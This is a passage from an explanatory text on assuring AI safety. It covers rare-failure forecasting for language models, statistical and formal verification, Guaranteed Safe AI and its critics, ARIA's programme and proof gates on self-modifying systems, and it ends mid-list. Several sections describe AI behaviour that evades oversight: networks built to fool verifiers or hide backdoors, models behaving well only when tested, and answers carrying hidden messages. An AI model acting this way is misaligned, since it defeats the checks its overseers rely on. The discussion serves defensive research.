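Developers of language models also want to know about failures that are too rare to appear in their tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a query can have a small chance of producing a bad response even if no bad response has appeared yet. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test query, measure the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour.
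2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to smaller fractions, such as one query in 100,000.

On this line, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of p by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2%, for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

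The straight line is an assumption. Extreme value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel type, but ten points are not enough to show that the pattern continues beyond the data. The method also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, so it does not cover attackers who adapt to the model.

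In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, and 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these large misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02.

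In most of these tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful text, which is quick to compute. In a smaller experiment that sampled actual responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half. The forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude more queries than the test set, while Jones and colleagues note that deployed models answer billions of queries a day. The method gives no δ, so its output is an estimate, not a certificate.

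Several groups have since worked on measuring small probabilities with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues sample from an altered version of the model that produces harmful responses more often, then correct for this by dividing each response's weight by how many times more likely the altered model was to produce it. If 50 of 500 samples are harmful, and the altered model was 1,000 times as likely to produce each of them, each counts as a thousandth of a response, so the estimated probability of a harmful response is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000.

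Sampling from the altered model needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for the same accuracy. But if the altered model rarely produces some kind of harm that the original can produce, most runs will underestimate the risk. The researchers checked their results against 10,000 direct samples per query. If the probability of a harmful response is one in 10,000, that many samples will contain about one on average, so the check provides little evidence about rarer events.

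Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their method periodically uses the model's internal activity to shift the sampling budget towards unfinished responses that look more likely to end in the rare event. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than with direct sampling.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare events in models that outsiders can only query. The method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with random prompts, keeps the fraction with the most extreme responses, generates similar prompts whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeats. If it keeps a tenth of the prompts three times and a fifth of the final set crosses the threshold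 for the rare event, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000. With as few as 200 queries, the paper estimates how often models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long responses.

Eshra and colleagues use artificial strings of tokens as random prompts, and their estimates vary a lot with how they generate them. They therefore call the results controlled reference measures and do not treat them as rates for real use. They also note that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which uses conversations closer to real ones, cannot measure sufficiently rare events.

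Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. About a third of the worst-query forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score for comparing estimators. The score can penalise underestimates more heavily, and it stays finite when an estimator returns exactly zero.

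### The case for tolerating a known risk

Requiring a proof can be too strict. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) object that formal verifiers treat all violations equally, so a single bad input invalidates a whole region. A verifier rejects a network that fails on a millionth of its inputs just as it rejects one that fails on half.

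One alternative to worst-case methods estimates the range of each node from random samples and then propagates bounds as usual. With at least 99% confidence, it certified image changes up to 3.6 times as large as those worst-case methods could prove safe. The additional changes it certified may include real violations, but for some queries that formal tools can't resolve, this method gives the only available answer.

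Sometimes it is better to relax the constraint. With a weight of 1.001, the example network breaks "y is at most 1" on half a millionth of the square, but a verifier can prove that y is at most 1.001. If an excess of 0.001 does no harm, proving the looser limit is enough. Relaxing the constraint doesn't work when the violations are rare but large.

Being too strict can also make a system less safe. Participants at the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* worried that overestimating the worst case would make systems overly cautious. For example, a car that brakes for every shadow is more likely to cause a rear-end collision. Rejecting an imperfect system can also do harm if the alternative is worse. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce overall risk because human surgeons fail fairly often.

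Other fields of engineering accept quantified risks. A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour still leaves about a one in ten chance that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will have at least one failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini consider this a reasonable requirement, given that an aircraft has many such systems. In their 2011 retrospective, they argue that society can choose to accept a higher risk if nobody can demonstrate the required rate before a system enters service. That is a political decision, and engineers should not disguise it by claiming more than their evidence supports.

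### When a statistical bound is enough

The expected harm is at most the number of uses, times the violation rate, times the harm from one violation. This holds without independence, provided that the inputs still follow the certified distribution. The number of uses has to include every copy of the system over its whole life. Some illustrative cases:

| System | Uses | Certified violation rate | Expected violations, at most | Is the bound enough? |
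|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo sorter | 1 billion photos | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | Yes, since each mistake costs someone a few seconds |
| Emergency shutdown, needed once a year | 40 demands | 1 in 10,000 | 0.004 | Yes, if a 0.4% chance of failure is acceptable |
| Flight controller in 1,000 aircraft | 100 million hours | 1 in a billion per hour | 0.1 | It would be, but real-time testing cannot establish it |
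| Public chatbot asked for dangerous information | 1 billion queries a day | 1 in a million | No limit, since users choose the queries | No |

The shutdown system needs about 30,000 tests without a failure for 95% confidence, which is feasible if engineers can simulate realistic emergencies. If the plant has a backup, it also matters whether the two systems fail independently. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands will fail together once in 100 million demands if they are independent, but could fail together as often as once in 10,000 if they share a weakness. Without evidence of independence, the plant's owner should assume the higher rate.

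For the chatbot, a limit on attempts gives some protection. If a query has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who repeats it 10,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one, but someone limited to 100 tries has only about a 1% chance. The limit does much less against someone who can find a query that is more likely to produce a harmful answer.

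## What a formal proof leaves uncovered

Repetition and attackers cause problems for a statistical certificate, but not for a formal proof that no input in the domain breaks the constraint. Such a proof rules out violations however often the system is used and whichever inputs in the domain an attacker chooses. The system can still do harm if its arithmetic differs from the arithmetic the proof assumes, or if the constraint leaves out that harm. The proof often also relies on a model of the system's surroundings, and the system can do harm if the surroundings behave differently.

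### Arithmetic

Most verifiers treat a network's numbers as real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so each operation's result is rounded. The rounding errors are tiny in most networks, but some choices of weights make them large.

Suppose a network computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, the earlier example of a sum that depends on the order of the steps, calls the result s, and outputs

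y = |x₁ − x₂| + 1 − s

In exact arithmetic, s is 1 and the network computes the same function as the example network, so y is provably at most 1. On a double-precision machine that adds the 1 first, s is 0, so every output is 1 higher and y exceeds the limit almost everywhere on the square. A verifier that uses floating-point numbers but happens to subtract first also gets s = 1, so it approves the network.

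In 2021, Zombori and colleagues exploited this to build networks that were far less robust than a complete verifier reported. They used the same method to hide a backdoor, a trigger that makes a network misbehave on command. Jia and Rinard showed that ordinary trained networks are vulnerable too, by finding inputs that changed a network's label even though a complete verifier had certified the label as stable.

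Szász and colleagues showed in 2025 that even if a verifier rounds its bounds outwards so that they always contain the exact output, they may not contain the deployed network's output, because the deployed network does not compute the exact output. They built networks that detect the order or precision of operations on the machine running them and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

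If nobody has tampered with the network, a safety margin is often enough to account for rounding error. If rounding can change y by at most 0.0001, a proof that y is at most 0.999 in exact arithmetic ensures that the computed value stays below 1. The engineer still needs a valid bound on the rounding error for the actual hardware. Szász and colleagues argue that proving a property for every value a deployed system might compute is much harder than proving it for the exact output.

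Developers also often convert weights to a shorter number format after training, and a proof about the original weights does not cover the converted ones. For example, the network ReLU(0.999x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(0.999x₂ − x₁) never exceeds 0.999 on the square. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common on AI chips, the nearest number to 0.999 is 1, so the converted network can output 1.

### Specification

A classifier that labels every image "stop sign" passes every local robustness query, because no change to the pixels ever alters its label. The proof is correct, but a car using this classifier would stop where there is no stop sign. Robustness is only useful if the classifier is also accurate, and nobody can prove that it is, because there is no formal definition of a stop sign.

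*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on what that person does with it, so a formal version of the rule would need a very detailed model of the world. The rule could instead forbid advice the chatbot "believes" is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

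Specifications therefore often use a proxy, something measurable that usually accompanies the harm. For example, a rule might require a delivery robot to stay at least half a metre away from people. This prevents most injuries, but it allows the robot to park in front of a fire exit. A planner that searches for the fastest route within the rule will use any shortcut the rule does not forbid, so a proxy that works for a simple robot may fail for a more capable one. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

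Writing the specification for the whole system can help, because engineers can formally define a collision even though they can't formally define correct pedestrian detection. But to prove that a car never collides with anything, they need a model of the car, the road and everyone on it.

### Environment

The earlier proof about two water tanks assumed that the controller shrinks the difference d between their levels by a fifth each minute, so that d becomes 0.8d. Suppose one tank has a leak that adds 0.2 to the difference each minute. Then d becomes 0.8d + 0.2, and a run that starts at 0.5 passes the limit of 0.9 in the eighth minute. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to these tanks because the leak violates its assumption about how d changes.

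A more cautious model can cover leaks of unknown size. If a disturbance adds at most w to the difference each minute, a difference of up to 0.9 stays within the limit when 0.8 × 0.9 + w ≤ 0.9, so w can be as large as 0.18. One proof then covers every leak up to that size, including leaks that come and go. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation because it allows everything the real system can do and possibly more.

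The controller also depends on its sensors. If the sensors stick and always show equal levels, the controller does nothing, and a leak of only 0.1 per minute raises the actual difference from 0.5 to more than 0.9 in the fifth minute.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people cautiously too, by specifying a set of things a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. A model this cautious may leave nothing useful to prove. For example, if the model allows a pedestrian to step into the road at any moment, a car can be proved never to hit one only if it stays parked.

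### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of 17 researchers that includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose building AI systems around these gaps. A guaranteed safe AI system has three parts besides the AI itself:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

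For instance, an AI might propose a power grid schedule that takes effect only if the verifier approves it. The AI can remain a black box, so nobody has to verify its network, which is far beyond what current tools can do. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong and keeping a trustworthy backup ready to take over.

They argue mainly that testing cannot provide enough assurance for very capable systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of release. A system might also recognise the test environment and behave well only there. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and that theirs makes them explicit.

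The proposal ranks verifiers by the strength of their guarantees:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 to 3 | Tests, from ad hoc ones to standardised and partly randomised ones |
| 4 and 5 | Automated searches for failures, at level 5 also using the system's internal states |
| 6 and 7 | Searches that would cover every possible input if they ran forever |
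| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much a search of finite length has covered |
| 9 | A bound on the probability of failure that is certain to hold, given the world model |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

In this scheme, strong guarantees require level 8 or higher. Level 9 includes both proofs that a constraint always holds, where the bound on failure is zero, and proofs that it fails at most once in a million uses. A bound inferred from a sample with no failures falls short of level 9 because an unlucky sample can make it false.

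World models and specifications each have their own scale. The world model scale runs from no model, through learned simulators and expert-audited models, to models proved to be sound simplifications of physics. Its top level needs no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. The specification scale runs from no specification, through hand-written rules for limited properties, to a complete account of everything people might want. A high level on one scale does not make up for a low level on another. For example, a level 9 verifier that uses a learned simulator proves a result about the simulator, which may not hold in the real world.

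The world model can include its own uncertainty. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 1,000, the bound is only 37% after 1,000 steps.

### The critics and the reply

Andrew Dickson critiqued the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal in detail in an essay, as did Zac Hatfield-Dodds in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds maintained Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users. Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's co-authors, answered both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

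**Model weights.** Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a network with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify, and that proofs which treat floating-point numbers as real numbers are irrelevant. Ammann largely agrees about the weights but says the proposal doesn't require proofs about them. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, adds in a comment that the AI can use any computation as long as it supplies a solution and a proof that a simple program can check. This answers the objection well when the output is a schedule or a program, although an approved controller still has to run in floating-point arithmetic. It doesn't help with a conversation, where the effect of an output depends on who reads it.

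**The world model.** Dickson objects that proofs apply to simplified models and not to the world. Formal verification covered the Perseverance rover's onboard software but not its landing on Mars. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal just moves the problem to the world model, and he would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

Ammann replies that a sound overapproximation must be accurate but need not be exact or use complete data about the starting conditions. Her example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained entirely in simulation. The simulation represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. She acknowledges that nobody proved a bound on this model's error. The example therefore doesn't show that a rough model can be sound, although it does show that one can be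 useful.

Ammann is right about closed systems such as the water tanks, where an engineer can measure the disturbances, add a margin and prove something useful. But the proof is only as reliable as the assumption that a leak never exceeds 0.18, which comes from measurements or engineering judgement. For systems that interact freely with people, nobody has yet found a model that allows for everything people might do and still rules out enough to prove much.

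Dickson says that advocates promise failure rates of zero, and that proofs will at best cover short periods. Ammann answers that a guarantee can also be a proved upper limit on the probability of failure, such as at most a 1% chance that a component overheats. Short periods can be enough if there is a backup controller. The verifier then only needs to check that, a couple of steps later, the system will still be in a state from which the backup can recover, much as a shield checks that a cart can still stop. This works when the system can return to a safe state, as a car usually can by pulling over. It doesn't work for a chatbot's instructions once someone has read them.

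Both critics doubt that anyone could prove a DNA synthesis machine safe. Hatfield-Dodds says such a proof would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that he and Max Tegmark only proposed checking orders against a list of sequences approved by, for example, a biosafety board. A proof that the machine makes only sequences on the list is plausible, but the safety of those sequences would then depend on the board's judgement.

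Dalrymple and colleagues give a more ambitious example, in which an AI verifies that the risk of harmful uses of a genetic sequence stays below a set limit. Ammann suggests rejecting a virus's sequence if any of its proteins could help the virus enter human cells. This would block some useful gene therapies. It would also miss sequences that are dangerous for other reasons, such as those that code for toxins, so the specification would still be incomplete.

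**Manipulation.** A very capable AI might hide messages or harmful effects in its answers. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that an answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If several answers are correct, the verifier can limit how much information the choice conveys. For example, choosing one of 1,024 acceptable schedules conveys up to ten bits. One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work has provably unique answers. Writing a report, unlike sorting a list, has no such answer.

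Ammann expects AI to make formal models much easier to write, and notes that success rates on one theorem-proving benchmark rose from 26% to 63% in a year. The benchmark does not measure how well AI writes models or specifications. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, but he doubted that it would help enough with models and specifications before it became dangerous.

Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These could show that the software is the verified version, but not that a valve in the plant still works as the model assumes.

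Ammann says the approach suits well-understood domains, such as power grids and supply chains, but is not a promising way to make chatbots safe. Hatfield-Dodds replied in a comment that this frustrates him, because advocates cite closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that they are necessary. He called the idea of useful sound overapproximations "risible" and the proposal "vaporware", and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the proposal was less than a year old.

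Hatfield-Dodds's first criticism is strong, because a proof about a power grid gives little assurance about the safety of a chatbot that people use to plan an attack on the grid. But Ammann argues that securing infrastructure would limit what dangerous AI systems could do, even if nobody could prove those systems safe. Hatfield-Dodds goes too far in dismissing sound overapproximations in general, since engineers already use them for simple controllers.

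He also says that a real guarantee would make it pointless to monitor a system while it runs. But the guarantee depends on the world model, and the monitor checks whether that model still fits the system's environment. Using both is sensible, although calling the result "guaranteed safe" is misleading.

Hatfield-Dodds also points out in his talk that developers may not use the verifier at all. He expects machine learning to outperform verified software at many tasks, and notes that a simple loop can turn a tool that recommends actions into an agent that takes them. Omohundro's answer is to secure infrastructure so that even a powerful AI cannot subvert it. That may be feasible for a synthesis machine with one digital input, but an AI on the open internet has many other ways to act.

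### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas so far is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. As described in its original thesis from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that powerful AI could do valuable work behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs, and to build agreement that such AI should be deployed only this way. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine teams would work on applications in safety-critical areas (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

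ARIA has since changed the programme substantially, and *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, November 2025) explains why it cancelled the machine-learning part. Dalrymple, who then led the programme, said that commercial AI models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to fund. A dedicated machine-learning team therefore seemed much less valuable than when the programme began, and he had thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select none of the applicants.

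ARIA then cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications but let existing projects finish. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme had relied on the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available, which had proved false. A gatekeeper offers little protection if anyone can run the model without it.

Ammann took over from Dalrymple and published a new thesis in May 2026. Ammann says in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, mainly by building tools that let AI agents write formally verified software. The £18 million once meant for machine learning has gone to these tools, and the first applications are in cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

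The published results are still modest and do not yet include the demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds asked for. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, which together are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. The one application with results on ARIA's programme page concerns pharmaceutical supply chains. That team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and identified promising uses, and is now working with industrial partners to build and test them. ARIA has also put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices.

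Better evidence that verified software can work comes from HACMS, an earlier American programme that used formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system. Ammann reports that these components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Software is the most favourable case for proof, because its specification can often be exact and its environment is largely other software. A call for proposals from ARIA (2026) describes the result of formal methods as proof that behaviour is "confined to its specification". According to the new thesis, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over more of the proving. The thesis includes funding for research on helping people check them.

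### Doubt with and without a number

A statistical certificate uses ε and δ to quantify part of the remaining uncertainty, but it usually doesn't include a number for the chance that its assumptions are wrong, for example because the inputs have changed.

A proof removes ε and δ but usually leaves more assumptions unquantified. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that a world model omits something that will cause an accident. If the system's violation rate within the model is known to be at most one in a million, proving that it is zero lowers the bound on the chance of an accident in one use from 1.0001% to 1%. The remaining 1% is the engineer's opinion, and rechecking the proof will not reduce it.

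Tests on real equipment can cover some of what a model omits. If a tank leaks, a sensor sticks or the processor rounds badly during the tests, the effects show up in the results even if nobody thought to model them. A simulated test lacks this advantage because the simulation is itself a world model.

Measurements can also bound how often some of a proof's assumptions fail. Suppose an engineer checks the tanks in 3,000 randomly chosen minutes and never finds a disturbance above 0.18. The zero-failure bound then implies, with 95% confidence, that larger disturbances occur in at most one minute in 1,000. If the minutes are independent, the chance of a whole day without one is at least 0.999¹⁴⁴⁰, or about 24%. The tanks may well survive a single large disturbance, but the proof no longer covers them once it happens.

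Neither a proof nor a test estimates the chance that the specification is wrong. For example, both methods can show that the levels in two tanks never differ by more than 0.9, but the tanks can still overflow together.

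## Proofs as gates on self-modification

A formal proof covers only the exact system that the verifier checked. Suppose the example network adjusts one of its own weights, so that its output becomes

y = 1.001 × ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The claim "y is at most 1" now fails on about half a millionth of the square, as in the earlier example of a learned weight that was off by 0.001. The old proof is still correct, but it applies to a network that is no longer running. A test on 3,000 random points would miss the failure 99.85% of the time.

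A self-modification is a change that a system makes, or proposes to make, to its own weights, code, prompts or tools after its last check. A gate is the procedure that decides whether to accept the change. The strictest gates require a new proof for every modification. They have no error rate that builds up over many modifications, but they are useful only if the system can find proofs for the modifications worth making.

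### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, usually the expected total reward over the machine's remaining life.

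The machine then works as follows:

1. The problem solver deals with the environment, while the proof searcher runs many short programs that try to write proofs.
2. One of these programs writes a candidate replacement for the machine's code, together with a proof about it. The program can extend the proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording what is currently in the machine's memory, so it cannot insert an invalid step.
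3. A checking routine tests whether the last line of the proof has the form: utility if the machine switches at time t₁ > utility if it does not switch at time t₁.
4. If t₁ has not yet passed, the routine waits for it and hands control to the replacement, which can rewrite almost everything, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality includes every better replacement that the current code might find later, so a proof shows that switching now is better than waiting, if the axioms are consistent. The left-hand side includes every modification that the new code would later make, so a rewrite that helps at first but leads to worse rewrites later should not satisfy the inequality.

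Expected reward is an average, so it can be high despite rare violations, just as average cost can stay within a limit despite them. Schmidhuber allows other utility functions, including worst-case ones, which a designer would need if a constraint must always hold.

Some rewrites are easy to justify. The machine only has to prove which of two utilities is higher, not calculate either, so a change that doubles the speed of a subroutine may need only a short proof. Changes to how a system learns are much harder to justify. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the proof with a statistical test, gives the example of a training program that proposes a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Whether this improves accuracy on new images depends on what those images look like, which nobody has axioms to describe.

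The search for proofs is also extremely slow. Schmidhuber's searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 30 instructions gets a share of 10⁻³⁰. If that program could write a proof in a microsecond, the searcher might take 10²⁴ seconds to find it, about two million times the age of the universe. The machine could rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it would first have to find a proof that the rewrite is useful.

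*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises a different objection: if an agent's goal concerns the outside world, its proofs depend on the prior probabilities its designers assumed, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This is a good objection to proofs about future reward, but it does not apply to a proof that "y is at most 1 on the square", which depends only on the network's arithmetic.

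### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose a system accepts an action only if it can prove the action is safe, and it considers handing over control to a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The system can't predict everything a more capable successor will do, only that the successor will have a proof for each action. To approve the handover, the system has to infer "this is true" from "the successor can prove this" for every statement the successor might prove.

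Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, showed that the simplest version of this reasoning fails, and called the problem the Löbian obstacle. It fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Here □φ means "the axioms prove φ". If the axioms prove □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, it is true"), then they also prove φ.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and is equivalent to □L → φ, or "if L is provable, then φ is true". Suppose the axioms prove □φ → φ. They then support this argument:

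1. If L is provable, then □L → φ is provable, because the two are equivalent.
2. If L is provable, then □L is provable too, because a program can check the proof of L.
3. Combining these, if L is provable, then φ is provable.
4. Anything provable in the case of φ is true by assumption, so if L is provable, then φ is true. That is what L states, so the axioms prove L.
5. Since L is provable, φ follows.

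A system whose axioms prove "whatever these axioms prove is true" can prove that 0 = 1, and therefore anything else, so its gate would approve every modification. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine cannot affirm the soundness of its current reasoning either, so the difficulty exists even before the system modifies itself.

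The obstacle arises only when a system would let an equally strong successor act on proofs that nobody else checks. If the successor submits each proof for checking, the original system can follow it line by line without assuming that all such proofs are right. A system can also prove that a weaker method is sound. For example, ordinary arithmetic is enough to prove that the ten-line checker for Farkas certificates never accepts a false one, because its soundness is a simple fact about adding inequalities.

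One way around this is to give each successor weaker axioms than its predecessor. A designer could start with arithmetic, add the assumption that arithmetic is sound, then add the assumption that the combined system is sound, and so on for ten layers. Each generation can prove that the next, with one layer fewer, is sound, but the layers run out after ten handovers.

*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests restricting which parts of its own code the machine may rewrite. If the gate stays fixed, people only have to trust one proof system, and they can do so from outside. But the machine then can't improve its own gate, except through changes that provably leave every verdict the same, such as making the checker faster. This is the most practical option for systems people build today.

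*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that have true knowledge and strong evidence for their beliefs, but do not always know whether they know something. This blocks the inference from "L is provable" to "□L is provable", so Löb's theorem no longer follows. But the inference is valid for formal proofs, since anyone who has a proof can check it. The logic may describe a cautious person well, but it doesn't help a gate that relies on ordinary proofs.

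A system can also give up certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve similar successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. Without certainty, small doubts add up over many modifications, just as small violation rates add up over many uses.

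### What undecidability rules out

A more sweeping objection starts from Rice's theorem (1953). If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no single procedure can decide correctly for every program whether that program has the property.

Given any program X, we can write a new program that runs X and outputs 2 if X finishes. The new program breaks the constraint "the output is at most 1" exactly when X finishes. A perfect checker for this constraint could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

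*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026, preprint) extends Rice's theorem to self-modification, which it treats as a computable rule that turns each program into its next version. The result requires that the rule depend only on what the program computes, that it make at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never answers anything count as unsafe both before and after the change. Under these conditions, no procedure can decide for every program whether the modification preserves its status as safe or unsafe. Keeping the same status under the rule is itself a property of what a program computes, so Rice's theorem applies to it.

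Gumbau Mezquita's theorem does not imply the preprint's conclusion that, even if a program is known to be safe now, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be. The preprint's own example is a counterexample. In that example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the modification removes every answer except the one for input 0. No program is safe after the modification, so an algorithm that always answers "it will not stay safe" is always right. The only undecidable question is whether the program was safe before the modification.

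The conclusion holds for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it always outputs 0 or 1, and the modified version outputs 0 until the first input where the old version outputs 1, then outputs 2 from that input on. Predicting whether a safe program stays safe then means predicting whether it ever outputs 1, which is as hard as predicting whether a program finishes. So the difficulty depends on the kind of modification, and developers can restrict which kinds they allow.

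Developers can put a fixed limiter after the example network, so that the system outputs min(y, 1). The output is then at most 1 whatever the weights are, so one proof covers every version of the network, even if it keeps changing forever. The preprint's abstract, however, claims that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply if developers restrict the permitted modifications, which would give up some capacity for self-improvement. This exception makes the result much weaker than the paper's title suggests.

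Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that decides a nontrivial behavioral property for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs. Engineers routinely prove properties of programs they designed to be verified. A gate can remain sound by rejecting every modification it cannot prove safe, though it will also reject some safe ones. A ReLU network of fixed size is easier still to verify, because its computation always terminates and complete verifiers for such networks already exist.

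Two other arguments in the preprint have similar limits. The first is that any verifier that checks only a finite set of inputs can approve a system that misbehaves on all the others. This is true of testing, but a verifier that analyzes the weights can cover infinitely many inputs, as the two-case proof for the example network does. The second is that only a general AI could supervise a general AI, so each supervisor would need its own supervisor. But a proof checker can be far simpler than the system that finds the proofs, and it does not need to modify itself.

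The preprint's argument about verification time is more convincing. If a system starts running its new version before the verifier has finished, it runs unchecked in the meantime. A gate therefore has to hold back each modification until verification is complete, which may take very long. Checking a fixed, finite system is possible in principle but may be infeasible in practice, just as chess is solvable in principle but has too many positions for any computer to search.

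### Reusing an earlier proof

When a network's weights change slightly, a verifier can reuse work from the earlier proof. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a way to do this when the architecture stays the same. The method starts with the old proof's tree of splits and favours the kinds of split that worked well there.

For the example network, the old proof split the square according to which input was larger. The verifier can reuse that split to check the new weight of 1.001. Where x₂ is larger, the output is unchanged, so the old certificate still works. Where x₁ is larger, y is now 1.001(x₁ − x₂), which reaches 1.001 at (1, 0). The verifier returns that point as a counterexample, and the gate rejects the change.

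*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) does something similar with an SMT solver. If the old network had a counterexample, the solver first looks for a counterexample in the modified network with the same ReLUs on and off. In one worked example, it found one after a single step. If the solver had ruled out every case for the old network, it tries to reuse its reasoning for each case. When the modification is large, the solver can reuse few of the old results, and the search may take longer than starting again.

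Sometimes a change to a network can be approved without a new search. Neither node in the example outputs more than 1, so changing one output weight by 0.001 moves y by at most 0.001. If a similar network had a proved maximum of 0.9 and a limit of 1, its developer could make 100 such changes before rerunning the verifier. A Lipschitz ball verifier uses the same idea to approve any weights within a certain distance of the verified ones.

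All these methods need a first proof to build on. Nobody has one for an entire large language model, so its developer has nothing to reuse when training it further.

### Requiring proofs for new code

Code is a better target than weights because programmers can often specify exactly what it should do. In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code, in which whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys the recipient's rules. A gate for an AI system that rewrites its own tools could work the same way:

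1. People write a specification, for example that a payment tool never spends more than a daily limit.
2. The AI writes new code for the tool and a proof that the code meets the specification.
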